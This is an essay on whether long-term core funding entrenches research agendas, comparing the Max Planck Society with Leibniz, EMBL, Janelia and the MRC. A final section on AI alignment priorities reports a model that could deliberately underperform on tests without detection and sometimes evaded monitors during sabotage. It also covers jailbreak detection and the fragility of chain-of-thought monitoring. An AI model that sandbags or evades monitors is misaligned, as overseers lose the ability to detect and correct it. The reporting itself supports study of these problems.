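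Most clusters took shape between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. They included astronomy and astrophysics, materials research, law, nuclear physics, the molecular life sciences, and research on behaviour and the brain. Most of them lasted for decades, and many grew. The law cluster, for example, grew from two institutes inherited from the Kaiser Wilhelm Society to seven by 2004. From the 1960s to the 1990s, legal research took almost half the resources of the Human Sciences Section.

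The historians attribute this to path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar ones easier later. An institute that already has telescopes, experienced engineers and partners abroad can start another astronomy project more cheaply than a newcomer can. Directors also needed allies to win votes. Until the 1980s, the Society recruited many directors from its own ranks, so a young scientist trained in one department could become head of another and later sit on the commission that chose the next director.

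New institutes often grew out of old ones in the same way. Balcar and Renn count this branching among the Society's main ways of renewing itself. Adolf Butenandt, President from 1960 to 1972, called the institute for biological cybernetics a model for founding institutes because it had developed from a working group at an existing one. The risk is low, since the Society can judge the people and their ideas before it commits to an institute. However, this approach favours subjects that already have someone inside the Society to develop them.

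That may help to explain why the Society missed some important fields or entered them late. Kocka and colleagues give these examples:

| Field | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Materials institutes missed the transistor, invented in 1947, and the early growth of the field | They concentrated on particular materials and their use in construction |
| Molecular biology | The Society fell behind in the 1950s and began to catch up in the 1960s | It made no systematic effort to follow developments abroad |
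| Evolutionary biology and ecology | They had little or no place beside molecular biology for decades | The molecular approach dominated the section, as it did internationally |
| Computer technology | The Society did not enter early enough to lead | West Germany lacked the venture capital and military spending available in the United States |
| Clinical research | It never gained a broad, lasting place despite enough money and the support of two Presidents | Biomedical research centred on molecules, not patients |

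Only some of these cases are examples of entrenchment. West German companies and other research organisations also missed the start of computing, so the Society's internal rules explain only part of that failure. Semiconductor research is a closer example, because the older materials institutes kept their staff and subjects after the war while a more important line of research developed elsewhere. Clinical research shows that a cluster can collectively defend its approach even when the Society's leaders want something else and can pay for it.

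Such a list looks worse than it should because the historians know which fields later became important, while the Society's committees in 1955 did not. A fair assessment would also count the fashionable fields that the Society sensibly ignored, though these are much harder to identify.

The clusters could also be very successful. The one in astronomy kept research traditions alive through several changes of generation, and Reinhard Genzel, a director at one of its institutes, shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. Molecular biology brought the Society several more Nobel Prizes. But because it was so dominant, the section lost much of its variety and committed itself to one view of life for decades. Evolutionary biology got its own institute in 2007, when the institute for limnology (the study of inland waters) in Plön took up the field. Kocka and colleagues think the Society could have done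 more in evolutionary biology as early as the 1970s.

The main danger in the life sciences was therefore conformity. The molecular biologists were working on what leading laboratories everywhere considered most promising, whereas an entrenched department keeps working on something that scientists elsewhere have good reason to abandon. The Society often compared its research with that of the United States to find gaps it should fill, and this kept it from falling too far behind. But the comparison did not help it find subjects that the leaders of a field had overlooked. Gruss raised this problem in his 2009 speech when he asked whether the Society worked at the limits of knowledge or was simply better than others within the mainstream.

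The way commissions judge candidates can make conformity worse. Kocka and colleagues criticise the use of impact factors, which are based on how often researchers cite a journal's articles. A new line of research seldom produces many highly cited papers at first, so this measure favours people in established fields. A Nobel Prize can overstate a candidate's future promise, because it usually rewards work done long before.

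### What broke the pattern?

The Society has nevertheless made large changes. In the mid-1950s, agricultural research had more institutes than any other subject in the Biology and Medicine Section. The Society closed or gave up most of them, although such a large group should have been well placed to protect itself. Agriculture had lost much of its political importance once West Germany had overcome its post-war food shortages, and the Society increasingly regarded the work as too applied. The resources from these institutes helped build up molecular biology.

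Successions also changed research agendas. When the radiation physicist Boris Rajewsky left the institute for biophysics, his successors turned it into a leading centre for research on cell membranes during the 1960s. The retirement of the geneticist Hans Nachtsheim made room for an institute for molecular genetics in 1964. Buarque and colleagues argue that dividing institutes into departments made such changes easier, because the Society could start something new after a retirement without extra posts or much extra money.

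But these successions took place while the Society was growing fast. The number of Scientific Members rose from 95 in 1955 to 202 in 1973, so supporters of a new field did not always have to take a post from an old one. When budgets stagnated in the 1970s, retirements continued and the Society still moved some money between fields, but it could not systematically build up new clusters.

Several of the biggest changes also began outside the Society. The Allied ban on military research after 1945 pushed physicists towards astronomy and space research. The institute for solid-state research, founded in Stuttgart in 1969, began as an initiative by young university scientists and had generous federal and state support. Its approach eventually replaced most of the older materials research. Funding tied to German reunification paid for most of the 18 institutes the Society founded in the east within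 a decade.

Old networks kept their influence even when the Society had new money to expand. When it asked its members for ideas in the early 1990s, they often proposed plans they had already discussed in the 1980s. The clearest case was a new institute for Earth system research in Jena, which followed a plan drawn up by atmospheric scientists at the institutes in Mainz and Hamburg. But the expansion also produced institutes that crossed the usual boundaries between disciplines, such as the one for evolutionary anthropology in Leipzig, founded in 1997.

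By 2011 only a quarter of the institutes still had roots in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, according to the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Annual Report 2011*. The Society had almost 40 institutes and other facilities in 1949, nearly all of them inherited, and much of the fall in their share came from growth. If all of them had survived, they would have made up about half of the roughly 80 institutes in 2011. A quarter is about 20, so roughly half of the original institutes had closed, left, merged or changed beyond recognition in just over sixty years. The report does not define what counts as having "roots" in the older organisation.

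The historians' findings may describe the present Society less well. Their study ends between 2002 and 2005, and recruitment has since become more open. Of the 204 directors appointed between 2002 and 2014, 109 came from institutions abroad. Outsiders are less likely to owe their careers to an existing cluster, although the directors who choose them may still prefer people who would fit into one. The Society financed the research behind the history, and Renn is one of the Society's directors. But the chapter's criticism is fairly severe, so the historians are unlikely to have simply protected their sponsor.

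### When a leading scientist dies

The best-known evidence that eminent scientists can hold back their fields comes from the United States, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). The title refers to a remark by the physicist Max Planck, for whom the Society is named. Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces those opponents.

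Among almost 13,000 elite life scientists, Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They mapped the narrow subfields around each scientist's recent work, using software that finds related articles in a medical database, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died. Early deaths are useful here because they seldom have anything to do with the state of the field. If scientists left whenever their subject was exhausted, a later change might be due to the exhaustion and not to their absence.

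After a star scientist's death, former co-authors published about 20% fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8% more. Within roughly five years, the new work had made up for the loss, and it was unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of the scientists who produced it came from outside the subfield and drew on different literature, so established rivals were not simply taking over.

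Few of the stars had been in a position to block others directly, for example as journal editors or members of grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Newcomers were less likely to enter fields where the star's former collaborators formed a close group or controlled access to funding and journals.

For the Max Planck Society, this evidence supports the idea that the departure of a powerful scientist can open a field to better work. But these subfields had become closed to newcomers even though most American life scientists depended on competitive grants and had to reapply for money every few years. Critics of permanent funding therefore cannot assume that ordinary grants would prevent entrenchment.

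When a Max Planck director retires, however, the remaining directors at the institute normally propose what should happen to the department. If they belong to the same cluster as the retiring director, they may play much the same part as the close-knit collaborators in the American study, and the field may stay closed even after its best-known figure has left.

A retirement at a department that is about to close differs from an early death in several ways:

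- Everyone knows about the retirement years ahead. Staff may leave and rivals may enter the field before it happens, so a comparison of the years before and after would miss part of the effect.
- The director is still alive, may keep a small group, and can go on writing, reviewing and advising. Outsiders who were reluctant to challenge the director may remain so.
- Closure breaks up the team and releases its posts. An American scientist's death need not close the university department where the scientist worked.
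- The Society may close a department because its field is already declining. Fewer papers afterwards would then not show that closure caused the decline.

The American study also measures a subfield's publications worldwide, while the Society has to decide what to do with its own posts. An 8% increase in papers by outsiders could be good for science even if none of them came from a Max Planck institute. And because the study covers only life scientists, it provides little evidence about historians or astronomers, who use very different equipment and publish at a different pace.

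### How good is the case for the model?

Supporters can point out that every directorship has a natural end. Kocka and colleagues argue that tying departments to individual careers encourages the Society to review lines of research, and stop them if necessary, within a manageable time. The Society also has no curriculum to cover, so it can drop a subject that a university would have to keep teaching.

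The long term before a department closes is a benefit when the research needs that time, as the search for gravitational waves did. On this view, protecting strong programmes that take a long time to produce results means accepting some delay in ending weak ones. This argument is persuasive for astronomy or the long-term study of climate, but less so for a field in which a cheap experiment can settle a question in six months.

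Critics can reply that closing a department when its director retires comes too late and changes too little. Twenty years is long enough for a field to rise and decline, and the people with the most influence over what comes next often work in neighbouring fields. The history of semiconductors and molecular biology suggests that giving directors autonomy does not ensure that the Society enters new subjects early. Many of its boldest moves needed new money or outside pressure, which a retirement does not provide.

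Some critics have the opposite worry, that tying a research programme to one person's career makes it harder to sustain work that should outlast that person. A successor may dismantle a good programme because it belongs to someone else. If 80% of new directors really do work in another field, some of them have probably replaced research that was still worth doing, so a high rate of change is not in itself a measure of success.

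Supporters have the stronger case that research agendas eventually change, though critics have good reason to doubt that they change quickly. A director cannot normally keep a department past retirement, and some institutes have changed almost completely. But the evidence does not show that the Society changes direction soon after a programme is no longer scientifically justified, and its procedures give little reason to expect this.

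### The missing comparison

Testing whether the model prevents entrenchment would require comparing Max Planck departments with similar groups that depend on grants. Neither the Society's rate of change nor the American study of early deaths provides this comparison.

A researcher could test whether core funding delays change, and by how many years, by comparing when Max Planck and university groups abandoned several dozen displaced methods. Suppose, for example, that a cheaper way of measuring proteins had appeared in 1995 and most laboratories had adopted it by 2000. The researcher would find all the groups that used the old method in 1995 and match Max Planck groups with university groups that had similar publication records, budgets and leaders' ages. The researcher would then record when each group stopped relying on the old method, and whether this happened because its leader changed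 course, lost funding or retired.

Matching directors with university professors would be difficult because the Society chooses directors for exceptional ability. Directors might switch methods sooner because they are better scientists, or later because they invented the old method and know how to get more out of it. Comparing the same scientists before and after they became directors would help, since their ability changes less than their funding when they move.

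The study would also have to include ideas that looked hopeless and later succeeded. Otherwise the system that abandoned topics fastest would always appear best. If university groups dropped a failing method four years earlier than Max Planck departments, but also gave up twice as many lines of research that later proved important, core funding might still be the better choice.

The Society appointed 204 directors between July 2002 and May 2014 alone, so there should be enough cases. A smaller study could focus on directors who died or left unexpectedly, because the timing would have little to do with their field's prospects. In each case, the researcher could compare the department's work before and after it lost its director with the work of a department whose director stayed.

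## How do other research institutes limit the life of a programme?

A Max Planck department can usually count on its funding until its director leaves. Other research organisations set different limits. In Germany, governments can stop funding a whole Leibniz Association institute after a regular review. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) limits how long a scientist can stay, while the Janelia Research Campus in the United States limited how long it would support a topic. The UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) is replacing its long-running units with centres that last up to 14 years.

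### Leibniz institutes: a review at least every seven years

The federal government and the German states jointly fund the institutes of the Leibniz Association. At least every seven years, they check whether each institute still qualifies for this money. They normally rely on an independent evaluation, which follows rules that the Leibniz Association adopted in 2012 and amended in 2018:

1. A review board, normally of no more than 16 people, visits the institute and writes a report on its work. This report makes no recommendation about funding.
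2. The Association's own Senate considers the report and any reply from the institute, then recommends whether the governments should continue the joint funding.

The Senate can recommend continued funding without conditions, or ask the institute to report by a deadline on how it has carried out the reviewers' advice. It can also recommend an earlier date for the next evaluation, or recommend that the governments end the joint funding. Ending the funding is a much heavier penalty than the Max Planck Society's, which is normally a cut of at most a quarter of a department's budget.

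Ending an institute's funding also penalises its good departments, so reviewers may hesitate to write a report that could lead to it. The rules partly address this problem by allowing the Senate to recommend that the governments stop funding one subdivision, even when the institute passes overall.

An institute knows roughly when its next review is due, and a request for a progress report or an early evaluation gives it further warning. But the Senate can recommend ending funding without first requesting either, and the evaluation rules set no wind-down period.

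The rules are meant to keep officials with a stake in the institute off its review board. The federal representative must not supervise the institute, and the states' representative must not work for the state where it is located. But officials from that state may attend everything except the board's closed meetings, and the committee that prepares the Senate's decision must hear from the responsible state ministry. A state that wants to keep its institute, as Lower Saxony did in 1996, therefore has a formal opportunity to argue for it.

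The Senate publishes its statement together with the review board's report and the institute's reply, so outsiders can check the result. The Leibniz Association's *Senate statements* cover at least six institutes reviewed in 2022. Anyone could use these documents to count how often the Senate has recommended ending funding, but no official total appears to be available.

In July 2025, following a review, the Senate recommended continued funding for the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB). ATB (2025) announced that the decision recognised its "significant transformation" since the previous evaluation. Readers can check this claim against the published review, which they cannot do for a Max Planck institute. The prospect of a review may have encouraged the transformation, but the institute might have changed anyway.

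### EMBL: nine years for a scientist

EMBL is an international life sciences laboratory with several sites, including one in Heidelberg. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, new group leaders receive a five-year contract. EMBL extends it only if its Scientific Advisory Committee gives a favourable review, and group leaders hired on these terms can stay on the staff for at most nine years. The laboratory pays for the leader's own post, a technician, an average of two doctoral students and a year of postdoctoral funding.

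This rule ends a person's post but leaves EMBL free to hire someone else in the same field. A topic could therefore continue for decades, with a new leader at least every nine years. In a laboratory with 45 group leaders, such a limit would create at least five vacancies a year on average. If each leader stayed for twenty years, as Max Planck directors typically do, there would be only two or three.

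Group leaders know the limit before they accept the job. A poor review can end their stay after five years, but no review can extend it beyond nine, so they gain little by lobbying reviewers for more time. The limit also makes some research difficult. A group leader who needs seven years to build and test an instrument has to begin almost immediately, and one in the seventh year has little reason to start work that will not produce results before the next job application.

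EMBL does not appear to publish how many group leaders leave because of the limit, and their departures attract less attention than the closure of an institute. Job advertisements show that the limit also applies beyond group leaders. In 2026, EMBL offered a human resources post for five years, renewable up to nine. EMBO's *Digital detective*, which advertises a post with a contract issued through EMBL, gives the same maximum. Human resources staff do not choose research topics, so the rule must have some purpose besides preventing entrenched agendas.

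The laboratory's overall direction follows a separate timetable. Its Director-General develops a new scientific programme every five years. When EMBL was looking for a Director-General to start in January 2019, its existing programme still had three years to run, so the new head would have time to learn about the laboratory before planning the next programme.

### Janelia: fifteen years for a topic

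The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, opened Janelia near Washington, D.C., in 2006. Janelia pays for its scientists' research itself and gives nobody tenure. About 12 years after it opened, its founding director, Gerald Rubin, and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, announced a plan in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* to have three research areas at a time, each lasting 15 years, and to replace one every five years.

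They argued that if Janelia succeeded in developing a new field, universities and other funders would take it up and Janelia's support would matter less. If Janelia failed, it should eventually give up. But they did not think anyone could predict how long this would take or recognise the turning point when it came, and a fixed term would remove the need to do either.

Rubin and O'Shea also wanted to create a sense of urgency. They had found that, unless managers pushed back, Janelia slowly drifted towards conventional research, protecting successful programmes and rewarding individual achievement. They chose 15 years because of the progress in Janelia's first 12, and offered no comparison with shorter or longer terms.

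The first new area, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, began in 2019 and studied how the brain makes thought possible. Janelia formed it from existing groups, so it partly refocused work already under way. The second, 4D Cellular Physiology, followed in 2022 and studied how cells work together in organs. Two other areas had no end date. According to Johns Hopkins' *Janelia Research Campus*, these were molecular tools and imaging, and computation and theory. Imaging was one of Janelia's original topics, so part of its earlier programme was exempt from the new limit.

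The two 15-year areas were due to end in 2034 and 2037, but in June 2026 Janelia decided to close both. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that six to eight laboratories working with rodents would have to leave. They have about three years to finish their projects and find new positions, and Janelia plans to give each researcher an additional $1 million. Janelia offered other groups the chance to change their focus. If the work ends in 2029, the two areas will have lasted about ten and seven years.

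In their place, Janelia will study *Danionella*, a small fish with see-through skin and no bone over the top of its brain. Scientists can watch activity across the whole brain of an adult fish, which they cannot do in a mouse. Janelia will also develop an artificial intelligence system to help analyse the results. Rubin called the project "a big, risky bet". The number of scientists working on the fish should rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026).

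Rubin described the researchers in the closing programmes as "first-rate", but said their work no longer met Janelia's main test, which is that it would not happen anywhere else. He and O'Shea had earlier hoped to avoid this kind of judgement by setting a fixed term. He may well be right about these programmes, since many laboratories study mice. But if leaders can recognise when other laboratories would do the work anyway, the original case for waiting 15 years is weaker than it looked.

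Two of the scientists who have to leave told McMurray they felt betrayed. Both asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. One, a group leader, said that four or five years was long enough to set up difficult experiments but too short to turn them into papers. Janelia had encouraged its group leaders to take on slow, risky projects and barred them from outside funding. Those leaving must now compete for jobs against people with more publications and a record of winning grants.

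Scientists elsewhere disagreed about the new direction. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, thought Janelia had probably picked the right animal for the problem. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington objected to spending so much on a niche topic of uncertain value while research money was scarce.

Part of the dispute is that the scientists understood a 15-year term as a commitment to support them for that long, while Janelia's leaders treated it as a period they could cut short. The 2019 plan did not bind HHMI to keep a research area open until its planned end, though it did include help for people who left. For example, a group leader who failed a review after ten years would receive about $1.5 million over two years.

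### The MRC: from units to 14-year centres

The MRC, part of the public body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has long funded research units at universities. A scientific director leads each unit, as at a Max Planck institute, but the MRC has also reviewed the units every five years. According to UKRI's *MRC institutes, units and centres*, a unit might no longer be needed because universities have taken up its approach. A unit may also have to change its form or direction.

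A unit reviewed every five years could still last for decades. The Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit has been at the University of Cambridge for almost 80 years. If the MRC had reviewed it every five years throughout, it would have passed about 15 reviews. The unit may have deserved these renewals, but a long run of them can also make the next one seem automatic.

The MRC is now replacing all its units with Centres of Research Excellence. Each centre addresses a particular medical challenge, and Chemistry World reported that the first two would work on gene therapies. Funding lasts for seven years at first. According to UKRI's *MRC Centres of Research Excellence*, a review in the sixth year decides whether a centre receives another seven. A centre that fails would therefore have about a year of funding left. Chemistry World also reported that the MRC expected to make up to two awards a year,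 so there could eventually be as many as 28 centres if all of them passed their reviews.

Existing units can apply to become centres, but they have to compete with other applicants. *Scientists fear funding threat to ‘stellar’ MRC research units* (Times Higher Education, March 2023) reported that their core budgets could also fall by as much as 70%. A unit receiving £10 million a year, roughly the maximum, would be left with £3 million.

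The Cambridge unit's current funding expires in 2027, about five years after the MRC announced the new model. Times Higher Education reported that Tim Dalgleish, one of the unit's programme leaders, called this "an end of an era". The unit later said it was discussing a transition to the new model with the university and the MRC, so its work may continue under another name and with less money.

UKRI's *MRC to change approach to unit and centre funding* reports that a 2020 review of the MRC's whole portfolio found "enormous strengths" in the units and centres, as well as room for closer collaboration and more agility. Poor reviews were not the MRC's reason for replacing the units. The 2020 review is the nearest thing to an evaluation of the old system, but it looked for ways to improve the portfolio and did not test whether the five-yearly reviews had closed the right units.

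Critics inside the units worried most about money and careers. Wendy Bickmore, who directs the MRC Human Genetics Unit in Edinburgh, said that smaller core grants would make it harder to do excellent science and develop people's careers. In Times Higher Education's *MRC unit closures a ‘disaster’ for curiosity-led research*, another scientist said that some of his colleagues of 20 or 30 years were gifted experimentalists who did not want to lead a group or were not suited to it. He feared that such posts would disappear.

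Grove reported in *Nobelists urge rethink on MRC unit funding changes* that a group of Nobel laureates also asked for a rethink. Patrick Vallance, then the UK's science minister, defended the plan in *Letter from Lord Vallance to Lord Winston*. He argued that natural turnover would free money for future challenges and that longer funding periods with a lighter review would leave scientists more time for research. He added that staff in the centres would have regular academic contracts with their universities.

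Patrick Chinnery, the MRC's executive chair, said that centres would have long-term financial security. Fourteen years is longer than a single five-year funding period, but a unit that expected to pass each review could plan much further ahead than 14 years, so the change probably makes established units less secure. Chinnery also had a personal stake in the new model, since it came out of a review he had led.

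### The rules side by side

The table gives the main limit in each system. The MRC appears twice because its old units and new centres follow different rules.

| Organisation | What ends | Trigger | Notice | How often | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | A department | Usually the director's retirement | Usually several years | 12 of about 270 departments in the early-2000s programme | Two history departments in Göttingen, 2006 |
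| Leibniz Association | Joint funding for an institute or part of one | A review at least every seven years | Review expected years ahead, but no set wind-down | No total available | ATB: continued funding recommended, 2025 |
| EMBL | A person's post | A poor review or nine years of service | Limit stated at hiring | No total available | A human resources post with the same limit, 2026 |
| Janelia | A research area | Officially 15 years, but leaders can decide earlier | About three years in 2026 | Both 15-year areas, neither at its planned end | The closures announced in 2026 |
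| MRC units | A unit's core funding | A five-yearly review, and now the change of model | About five years for the Cambridge unit | All units are losing the old form of funding | Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2027 |
| MRC centres | A centre's funding | A review in year six, or 14 years | About one year after a failed review | None has reached year six | None yet |

### A fixed date or a review?

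With a fixed end date, staff can plan their next job, the organisation knows when the money will become available, and reviewers do not have to call a colleague's work obsolete. Powerful scientists also have less to lobby about, because the decision does not depend on anyone's opinion of the programme. Supporters can still campaign against the rule itself, as the Nobel laureates did against the MRC's new model, but they have to argue about every unit, not just their own.

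The drawback is that good programmes end along with bad ones. A review can avoid this if the reviewers know enough and are willing to be critical, but people who would lose their jobs if the programme closed have a strong reason to press for renewal.

Suppose ten programmes have each run for 15 years and cost €4 million a year, and only four are still the best use of the money. A fixed end date would close all ten. A lenient review might keep those four but close only three of the other six. If the next review is seven years later, the three weak programmes left open would cost another €84 million by then.

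Whether the fixed date or the lenient review does more damage depends largely on what happens to the four good programmes. A scientist who leaves EMBL after nine years can continue their work at a university, and Janelia's transition money helps people take their research elsewhere. A fixed date may then delay good work without ending it. The loss is much greater when the work depends on a large instrument, or on a team that nobody else will hire as a group.

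A fixed end date can also distort research in the years before it. In the twelfth year of a 15-year programme, a scientist is unlikely to begin an experiment that needs five years. Regular reviews create a similar problem if scientists choose quick projects to have results to show, but good reviewers can at least recognise when a slow project is making progress.

EMBL and the MRC's new centres combine the two methods. Reviewers can end support early, but they cannot extend it past a maximum. If reviewers are too generous, a weak EMBL group gains at most four extra years and a weak MRC centre seven. A Leibniz institute has no such maximum, so a series of generous reviews could keep it open indefinitely.

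The Max Planck Society also has a review and an end date, but its reviewers cannot close a department early. If a review halfway through a director's term could end a department, the Society's system would be closer to EMBL's, but directors would lose some of the security that allows them to start fifteen-year projects.

Nobody seems to have compared results across these organisations. Rubin and O'Shea were confident that Janelia had done work that would not have happened elsewhere in the same time, but they were judging their own institution and said the work's importance would take another decade to become clear. Janelia then ended both of its 15-year areas early, so it is unclear whether a full term would have produced better research.

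## How quickly do priorities in AI alignment change?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers can drop a favoured method within a year or two, but some of the problems they work on have been open for more than twenty years.

The best-documented changes in priorities are those that organisations chose to announce. Teams that keep the same priorities have less to announce, so the well-known cases probably make priorities across the field seem to change more often than they do.

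### Methods that lost ground

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, calculates with huge quantities of numbers that nobody can read directly. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that splits a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each component would match a concept people recognise.

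In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to learn more about how sparse autoencoders work and to apply them to larger models. In 2025 the team made this research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not.

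They tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a model. Some requests included a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity, was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A detector based on one component of a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 components could fit them, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

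The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other studies reached similar conclusions. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. The two studies were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

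Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, countered that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce a better detector, so the failure was stronger evidence of the limits of interpretability in general than of a problem with sparse autoencoders. If he is right, switching from one interpretability tool to another would be too small a response.

The DeepMind team turned to other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive, but it left open a return to sparse autoencoders. By 1 December 2025 it had changed course again, moving away from reverse-engineering models and towards work that researchers could test on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Both changes came within a year, whereas a Max Planck advisory board normally visits every three years.

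Chain-of-thought monitoring weakened because the models changed. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In August 2026, OpenAI was still expanding its use of the method.

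OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text.

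OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding tool. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could be because misbehaviour had become harder to detect.

The method lost some of its value just over a year after the 2025 warning. OpenAI still calls preserving the method a core goal, but says it also needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

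Commercial choices could weaken the method further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped Transformers, which run their internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly and can do more work without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

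### Changes of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is a non-profit organisation founded in 2000. Its 2024 strategy update gives an unusually long record of its priorities:

| Period | Main priority |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | Aligning such systems |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival |
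| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research that relied more on engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

That is six changes in 23 years, or about one every four years. MIRI's original plan assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, decided this was wrong, and MIRI began to work on alignment instead.

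In December 2020 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. This was the leaders' own judgement, and they had no equivalent of DeepMind's comparison with linear probes. Outsiders could not easily check it because MIRI kept its research private by default. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, a later research push had also produced essentially nothing, although it had been the right bet.

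MIRI said it turned to policy in 2023 mainly because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By November 2025 its Technical Governance Team had published an example of such an agreement, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research.

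Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who disagreed with the decision, thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. Lack of money does not seem to have forced the change. MIRI had enough reserves for two years at the end of 2024, according to a summary of its update, although that was a year after the new strategy began.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a much shorter life. The company set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. It expected the team's research priorities to change substantially. The immediate aim was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, according to The Decoder.

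Ten months later, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams. Leike said safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power it had been promised.

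OpenAI gave organisational reasons, while Leike cited resources and the company's priorities. Neither cited a research result that counted against the team's approach. Weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Safety and Security Committee that he would lead, according to a separate report in Fortune (2024). Its task was to make recommendations on safety decisions, which would not replace the team's research.

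Some of that research continued at a competitor. Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the researchers who had left OpenAI. Two years later he and Leike co-authored an Anthropic study on automating alignment research, which had been Superalignment's central aim.

A new agenda can also coincide with new leaders, as it often does in a Max Planck department. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent very large-scale suffering, changed its executive leadership in January 2025, and its new research director left in August. During the same period, it focused its experiments more clearly on how undesirable personas emerge in language models. The timing alone does not show that the departures caused the change in focus.

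### Could automated research speed things up?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back. They built AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers. Anthropic presented the study in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A month earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced safety failures with little human help.

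In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten failures that benchmarks could already measure. These included deception, obeying jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model:

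1. Each agent studied earlier research and results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
2. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

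The agents repeated these steps for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model avoided deception in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 30 of the 40 points between the model's original score and 100%, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined several benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If a method made no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its combined score would be zero.

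Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 alignment researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for people, uses the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

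Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computing power for training. By comparison, one researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

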